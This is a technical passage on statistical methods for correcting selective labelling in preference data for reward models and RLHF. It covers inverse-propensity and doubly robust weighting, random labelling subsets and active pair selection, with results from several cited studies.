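Recent work on language models shows that weights can change the result of ordinary fine-tuning, though most of it uses weights for purposes other than correcting for selective labelling. *PriFT* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions with different weights on individual tokens. The model moved quickly away from its pretrained state when the weights were based on its current predictions, and stayed closer when they were based on the original model's predictions.

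*DataFlex* (2026) reviews several weighting methods, including one that improved performance by giving larger weights to examples with a high loss. If an algorithm has oversampled borderline pairs, which have a high expected loss, the correct inverse-propensity weights do the opposite and reduce the influence of those pairs. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), another survey, warns that badly calibrated weights can destabilise training or give too much emphasis to a narrow set of examples.

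*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested weights that were true probability ratios. The models learned to solve simple numerical problems from examples in their input, and the weights made the mix of training problems approximately uniform. The gains from weighting were small when the distribution shift was large and practically negligible for one family of distributions.

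### Reweighting for a changed policy

The closest positive evidence for reward models comes from Ackermann and colleagues, whose weights follow the changing policy and do not correct for selective labelling. If q(A) is the probability that a model writes completion A for a given prompt, the weight of a pair is

w = (q_new(A) × q_new(B)) / (q_start(A) × q_start(B))

The chance that people prefer A to B does not appear, because it is the same for both policies. Language models give every completion a probability above zero, so overlap holds in principle.

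In practice the weights become very large, because each q is a product over all the tokens in an answer. If the new policy makes each token just 5% more likely, the ratio over 200 tokens is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Random variation between pairs matters even more than this common factor. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 tokens per pair, the 278,496 training pairs in these experiments would have an effective sample size of about 93.

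The error bound has the same problem. With n labelled pairs, a maximum weight of W and a maximum loss of C, the weighted reward model's expected loss exceeds the best possible one, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

4W × R + W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

where R measures how well the family of reward models can fit random noise. With W = 17,000 and 95% probability, the second term alone is about 88 times C, so the bound says nothing useful. The flattening that Ackermann and colleagues use turns 17,000 into 1.01, which makes the bound much tighter, but only for a target close to the original unweighted loss.

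Their method alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After the policy has trained on 100,000 samples, they retrain the reward model on the original labels with new weights, then resume training the policy. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. They used a larger reward model to label the training data and to evaluate the final answers. They always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one, so the labels had none of the noise of human judgements.

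The table shows how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer. Standard RLHF trains one reward model and then the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) adds weights to DPO.

| Task and model | Standard RLHF | DPO | WPO | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 73.6% |
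| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 69.5% |

The reweighted method won in every row, by wider margins on summaries than on chatbot answers, though only the first row averages several runs. It also beat a method that retrains the reward model on new outputs with artificial labels in all four settings that included both. In a separate summarisation test with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

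WPO, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, weights each pair by the current policy's probability of writing its two answers, without dividing by the starting model's probability. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the starting model was equally likely to write every answer. Suppose the starting model wrote answer A 1% of the time and answer B 0.1% of the time, and the new policy writes them 1% and 0.5% of the time. In 1,000 samples from the starting model, A would appear about ten times and B once. Dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 5, so their total weights are 10 and 5, the same 2-to-1 ratio as in the new policy. WPO's weights of 0.01 and 0.005 give a ratio of 20 to 1, which favours A even more than the original samples did. In Ackermann and colleagues' own results, WPO did better than DPO in only three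 of the six settings, although they describe it as a consistent improvement.

It is unclear how much of the reweighted method's success comes from the weights, because the method also changes the drift penalty to measure drift from the previous round's policy instead of from the starting model. In a single run with Pythia 1B, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so the penalty change alone produced about two-thirds of the three-round improvement.

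The rest could come from the weights, from retraining the reward model, or from resetting parts of the training algorithm at the start of each round. Ackermann and colleagues do not report a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show how much the weights contribute.

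## Can a better estimator or a better way of collecting labels do more than weighting?

Weighting uses only the labelled pairs, which are 1,400 of the 10,000 in the running example. The developer also has the text of the other 8,600 and could predict which answer people would prefer in each. A doubly robust estimator uses such predictions and corrects them with the weighted labels. It can be more precise than weighting and can tolerate errors in the selection probabilities, but it still requires ignorable selection. If selection depends on the preferences themselves, the developer usually has to collect labels differently.

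### Predictions corrected by labels

Let g be the reward gap that the reward model assigns to a pair, y the label (1 if people prefer the first answer, 0 otherwise) and q a prediction of the chance that y is 1. The prediction could come from an earlier reward model or from a language model that acts as a judge. The doubly robust loss for the pair is

ℓ(g, q) + (S / π) × (ℓ(g, y) − ℓ(g, q))

Every pair in the pool contributes the first term, the loss measured against the prediction. Labelled pairs also contribute the second term, which corrects the prediction and is weighted by the usual 1/π.

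The logistic loss equals ln(1 + e^g) − yg, so it is linear in the label. The two terms therefore combine into a single logistic loss with a new label:

ỹ = q + (S / π) × (y − q)

An unlabelled pair keeps its prediction. Suppose q is 0.6 and π is 0.05. The new label of a labelled pair is then 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 8.6 if people prefer the first answer, and 0.6 − 20 × 0.6 = −11.4 if they prefer the second. The new labels are right on average, even though neither of these numbers is a probability. If people prefer the first answer in 70% of such pairs, the labelled ones average 0.7 × 8.6 − 0.3 × 11.4 = 2.6, and the average over all pairs is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 2.6 = 0.7.

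### When the predictions or the probabilities are wrong

Among pairs with the same recorded features, let p be the true share of people who prefer the first answer, π the true selection probability and π̂ the developer's estimate of it. If selection is ignorable, the expected new label is

q + (π / π̂)(p − q) = p + (1 − π / π̂)(q − p)

The last term is the error. It is zero if either the probabilities are right (π̂ = π) or the predictions are right (q = p), so statisticians call the method doubly robust. In the running example, the true share preferring detail is 64%. The table shows the share that the one-parameter reward model would learn.

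| Prediction, short / long | Probability used, short / long | Predictions alone | Hájek weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% (wrong) | 5% / 50% (correct) | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| 70% / 40% (correct) | 2% / 50% (wrong) | 64% | 67.3% | 64% |
| 60% / 60% (wrong) | 2% / 50% (wrong) | 60% | 67.3% | 76% |

If both the predictions and the weights are wrong, the result can be worse than either method alone. In the last row, the prediction for short pairs is 10 points too low and their weight is 2.5 times too large, so the correction adds 25 points instead of 10. Small errors have little effect because they multiply. If the prediction is off by 2 points and the weight by 10%, the result is off by only 0.2 points. Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights, as in Hájek weighting, also reduces the error and would lower the 76% to 67.3%.

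Predictions do not help with quality-driven selection if the predictor was trained on the same ratings. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred the more detailed answer, but 82% of the ratings favoured it. That predictor would also predict 82%. Comparing its predictions with the ratings would then reveal no error to correct, so the doubly robust estimate would stay at 82%.

With ignorable selection, the main benefit of adding predictions is precision. The variance depends on how far the labels are from the predictions, so predictions based only on length add little. Predicting 70% for short pairs and 40% for long ones gives a standard deviation of 1.80 percentage points, the same as weighting by estimated selection probabilities. Suppose instead that a judge reads the text and can distinguish the three-quarters of short pairs where people prefer detail 90% of the time from the quarter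 where they prefer it 10% of the time. The standard deviation then falls to 1.19 points, roughly what 2.3 times as many labels would achieve.

### A convex loss with no lower limit

The slope of the new loss with respect to the reward gap g is σ(g) − ỹ. The loss's second derivative, σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), doesn't depend on the label and is always positive, so the loss is convex in the gap, like the ordinary logistic loss. But if ỹ is 8.6, the slope is always between −8.6 and −7.6, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

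This does not affect the one-parameter model, which must give every pair the same gap and so responds only to the average label of 0.64. But a neural network that recognises individual pairs can keep widening the gaps for labelled pairs, which pushes the total loss towards minus infinity. An ordinary weighted loss cannot fall below zero, so memorised pairs eventually stop influencing training.

A developer can avoid the extreme labels by correcting the predictions before training. For a linear reward model, they adjust the predictions until the weighted errors, multiplied by each of the model's features, sum to zero. Training on the adjusted predictions then gives the same parameters as the doubly robust loss, and every target stays between 0 and 1. For a large network, the match with the doubly robust loss is only approximate.

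### Doubly robust training of the policy

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the same idea to train a policy. Their method, Doubly Robust Preference Optimization (DRPO), estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's answers to those of the reference policy, the model that wrote the labelled answers. A preference model predicts the outcome, and each human label then adds a correction:

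½ × (w(A) − w(B)) × (y − q)

Here w is the new policy's probability of writing an answer divided by the reference policy's. Suppose the new policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write A and half as likely to write B. If the preference model predicted a 60% chance that the person would choose A, and they did, the correction is ½ × (3 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

Xu and colleagues checked the double robustness on film reviews, using a simulated judge so that they knew the true answer, 68.1%. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy by using the language model from before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error became small when at least one of the two was right, but barely fell after 800 comparisons when both were wrong.

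GPT-4o also judged answers from policies trained with each method. On summaries of Reddit posts, DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On chatbot dialogue, a version of DRPO that assumes Bradley–Terry preferences beat ordinary reinforcement learning 57% of the time but only about matched DPO.

The propensity in DRPO is the probability that a model wrote an answer, not that someone judged it. Every pair in the dataset has a label, so these results are not evidence about annotator selection. If annotators had favoured long answers, the developer would also have to divide by the selection probabilities. When the reference policy is unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating it from the labelled answers. This estimate would capture some of the excess of long answers, but it could not capture a rule that selects near-ties, because DRPO assumes the two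 answers in a pair are independent.

### Correcting AI labels with trusted ones

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, come closer to the problem of selective labelling. They combine many labels from an AI judge with a smaller trusted set, in which each pair has both a trusted label and an AI label. Their debiased version of DPO minimises

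average loss with AI labels − weighted average of (loss with AI label − loss with trusted label)

This is the doubly robust loss with the judge's verdict as the prediction. The correction is zero when the judge's label matches the trusted one. The weight is a pair's frequency in the AI-labelled data divided by its frequency in the trusted data. It can be estimated with a classifier that distinguishes the two sources. In the running example, the AI judge would label the whole pool, the trusted set would be the 1,400 selected pairs, and the weights would again correct for the oversampling of long pairs.

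Xia and colleagues tested this on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. They biased the judges, for example towards longer summaries, until the judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. The trusted labels, which made up 20% of the data by default, also came from models: a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. The table shows how often the trained policy's summaries beat reference summaries.

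| Training method | Win rate, Haiku as judge | Win rate, GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the mixed labels | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Debiased DPO, all weights set to 1 | 74.0% | 73.6% |
| Debiased DPO, estimated weights | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| DPO with trusted labels for every pair | 81.6% | 77.2% |

Most of the improvement over mixed labels came from correcting the judge's errors. The weights added 0.5 to 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.1 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. The trusted pairs came from existing datasets and the AI-labelled pairs from the model in training, so the two sources differed. Nobody had chosen which pairs to judge, and the weights could matter more where selection is stronger.

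A second method by the same team, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It raised the win rate on summaries from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as judge, but slightly lowered it with GPT as judge. DIPO worked better with weights limited to between 0.8 and 1.25 than with a wider range. In the running example, the weights are 2.8 and 0.28 after scaling, so the same limits would remove most of the correction. Xia and colleagues leave active data collection and trusted comparisons that are not independent to future work.

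### Assigning texts at random

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) considers readers who choose what to read. People who use hate speech are more likely both to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly. A model trained on their ratings could learn that hateful text is good.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to give annotators texts at random. Their method, causal preference optimization (CPO), weights each rating by the new model's probability of generating the text divided by the text's probability in the randomised dataset. A doubly robust version adds a model that predicts ratings, which can learn from a larger dataset without random assignment. Since the developer knows the assignment probabilities, bad predictions do not bias the estimate. However, Lin and colleagues used estimated probabilities in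 their experiments because these worked better, so this guarantee against bias does not strictly apply to their results.

In one experiment, people read short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and then rated how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every rating used to train the prediction model. A method that relied only on the predictions got significantly worse, while the doubly robust method did not.

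With the correct ratings, however, plain weighting beat the doubly robust method on this dataset. The ratings were noisy and the prediction model was a simple linear regression, so the model may have added more noise than it removed. On a hate-speech dataset, the doubly robust method did better than plain weighting, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Small differences are hard to interpret here because GPT-4 was the judge, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with one another even less, at 0.17.

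### A random subset and a minimum labelling rate

Developers can use the same approach for pairs by labelling a uniformly random subset of the pool and keeping it out of training. Every pair in the pool has the same chance of being selected, so the subset's unweighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool. Developers can then check whether weighting helped.

In the running example, weighting lowers the one-parameter model's loss from 0.702 to 0.653. With 300 random labels, the difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 0.017, so the improvement would be clearly detectable. In the variant where people prefer detail in 70% of short pairs and 68% of long ones, the losses differ by only 0.00025. Detecting that difference would take over 30,000 random labels, but in that case it hardly matters whether weighting is used.

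Labelling a random subset can also reveal quality-driven selection, which balance and calibration checks cannot detect. If 82% of voluntary ratings favour the more detailed answer, but only about 60% of 100 random labels on the same kind of pair do, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The random labels must come from the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn, because paid annotators and users may disagree for reasons unrelated to selection. These people must also judge nearly every pair in the subset, or they introduce selection again.

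A minimum labelling rate gives every pair in the pool at least a fixed chance of being labelled. This guarantees overlap and caps the weights. With a 2% minimum, no weight exceeds 50, and the minimum adds at most 200 labels in a pool of 10,000. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, each with a hedged and a confident answer, the developer expected a single label, which would have a weight of 1,000. A 2% minimum would yield about 20 labels with a weight of 50 each.

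In the running example, the developer could label 10% of short pairs and 30% of long ones. The total would still be 1,400 labels, but the standard deviation of the weighted share would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 percentage points. The minimum applies to the final selection probability, so the sampler must send out enough extra pairs to replace those that annotators skip or filters remove.

### Following up people who did not rate

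If the labels come from voluntary ratings, the developer can ask a random sample of the people who did not rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, users rated 220, with 180 ratings for the more detailed answer and 40 against. Among the 780 who did not respond, 420 preferred the more detailed answer, or 54%. If the developer asks 100 of them at random and all reply, each reply counts for 7.8 people. The combined estimate is

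0.22 × 82% + 0.78 × 54% = 60%

which is the true share. Its standard error is about 4 points. The follow-up also shows that people who prefer the more detailed answer respond 30% of the time and the others 10%. The developer can use these rates to weight later ratings, as long as people's habits do not change.

The follow-up's response rate matters more than its size. If 90 of the 100 people reply, the overall share could fall anywhere within a 7.8-point range, depending on how the other ten would have answered. If few people reply, and those who prefer detail are again three times as likely to reply, the estimate would be 79%, hardly better than the original 82%.

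A cheaper test is to ask a random half of users for a rating. Suppose the request raises the response rates to 60% among people who prefer the more detailed answer and 40% among the others. The share of ratings for that answer is then 69% with the request and 82% without it. Since the two halves have the same preferences on average, the difference must come from who responds. But the test can miss a bias. If the request raised the rates to 60% and 20%, people who prefer the more detailed answer would still be three times as likely to respond as the others, and the share would be 82% in both halves.

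Developers should also record what drove the selection as it happens, because it can be impossible to reconstruct later. Besides the logged probabilities, they can keep the score the sampler used, the list an annotator saw and its order, the pairs people skipped, and the individual votes on pairs that a filter discarded. With those votes, they can undo a disagreement filter by restoring the discarded pairs.

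### Is it worth selecting pairs at all?

If the developer in the running example had drawn the 1,400 pairs at random, the estimated share preferring detail would have had a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of 1.8, and the developer would not have needed weights. Active selection is worthwhile only if each label improves the reward model enough to make up for such losses of precision.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports some of the best evidence that it can. Its practical rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

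margin of error of the reward gap − size of the estimated reward gap

A pair with an estimated gap of 1.5 and a margin of 1.0 scores −0.5, because the gap exceeds the margin and the better answer is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.4 scores 0.3, so it is more urgent to label despite its smaller margin.

In a theoretical example with d unrelated kinds of comparison, one of them a near-tie with a gap of ε, this rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, while a rule that only reduces the largest uncertainty needs about d/ε². If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, those are 200 and 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

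The researchers tested the rule on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data by training a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 model in batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the head predicted held-out preferences better with labels selected by this rule than with labels selected at random or by four other rules. Reward models trained this way also tended to pick better answers out of eight, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. The test pairs were a random part of the dataset, so any harm from unweighted selection would have lowered the measured accuracy.

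The theory assumes a correctly specified reward model, so it does not rule out the bias that selecting near-ties can cause when the model is misspecified. A second algorithm in the paper collects new labels for all the selected pairs at the end. Its formal guarantee requires that earlier answers did not influence which pairs went into the final fit, and meeting this condition takes substantially more labelling.

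Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend choosing a varied set of pairs rather than only near-ties. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. This matrix sums p(1 − p) times the products of the feature differences over all chosen pairs, where p is the predicted probability that the first output is preferred. Suppose a reward model has one parameter for detail and one for warmth, and every pair is a near-tie, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25. Ten pairs that differ only by one unit of detail give a determinant of 2.5 × 0 = 0, because they contain no information about warmth. Five of those pairs and five that differ only by one unit of warmth give 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56.

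D-optimal selection and a variant that takes earlier labels into account performed best among eight methods tested on two datasets with three language models, and their results were more stable. The labels came from other reward models, so the tests did not include the inconsistency of human labelling.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) selects from pairs that already have labels. It keeps the 10% with the smallest gap between an existing model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. The table shows the resulting reward models' average scores on RewardBench, a standard test.

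| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected pairs beat random ones every time, but the method saves training time, not labels, and it makes selection depend directly on the label. If the existing model scores answer A one point above B, the gap is +1 when the annotator chose A and −1 when the annotator chose B. Qi and colleagues rank negative gaps as the smallest, so a cut-off at zero would keep the pair only if the annotator chose B. Selection can also harm the mix of skills the model learns. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, training on the selected Skywork pairs gave a score of 61%, compared with 63% for random pairs and 84% for the full dataset.

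Lin, Lu and colleagues did the opposite, discarding the pairs with small gaps, and also reported better reward models. The contradiction suggests that the best rule depends on the dataset, its label noise and the test.

The main evidence for random selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, in which Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on freshly generated answers, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection did not consistently improve win rates over random selection, and each active selection cycle took about 20 times as long.

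Active selection did help with the fragile Gemma 2B model. With one judge, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average because some runs collapsed. Active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which picks the prompts with the most unpredictable answers and then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. So their result does not contradict the successes of near-tie rules or D-optimal design. They also trained a policy directly, and its fresh answers may already have been varied enough for random pairs to work well. The extra computing time matters less if people supply the labels, and in Shen and colleagues' setup, retraining the reward model on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes.

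Selection can also do harm when the labels are biased. In Du and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, selecting pairs by entropy did much worse than selecting them at random. A developer can compare the two approaches by training one reward model on 500 selected pairs and another on 500 random pairs, then testing both on a separate random set. If the two models disagree on a fifth of 1,000 test pairs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test could miss a gain of less than about 3 points.
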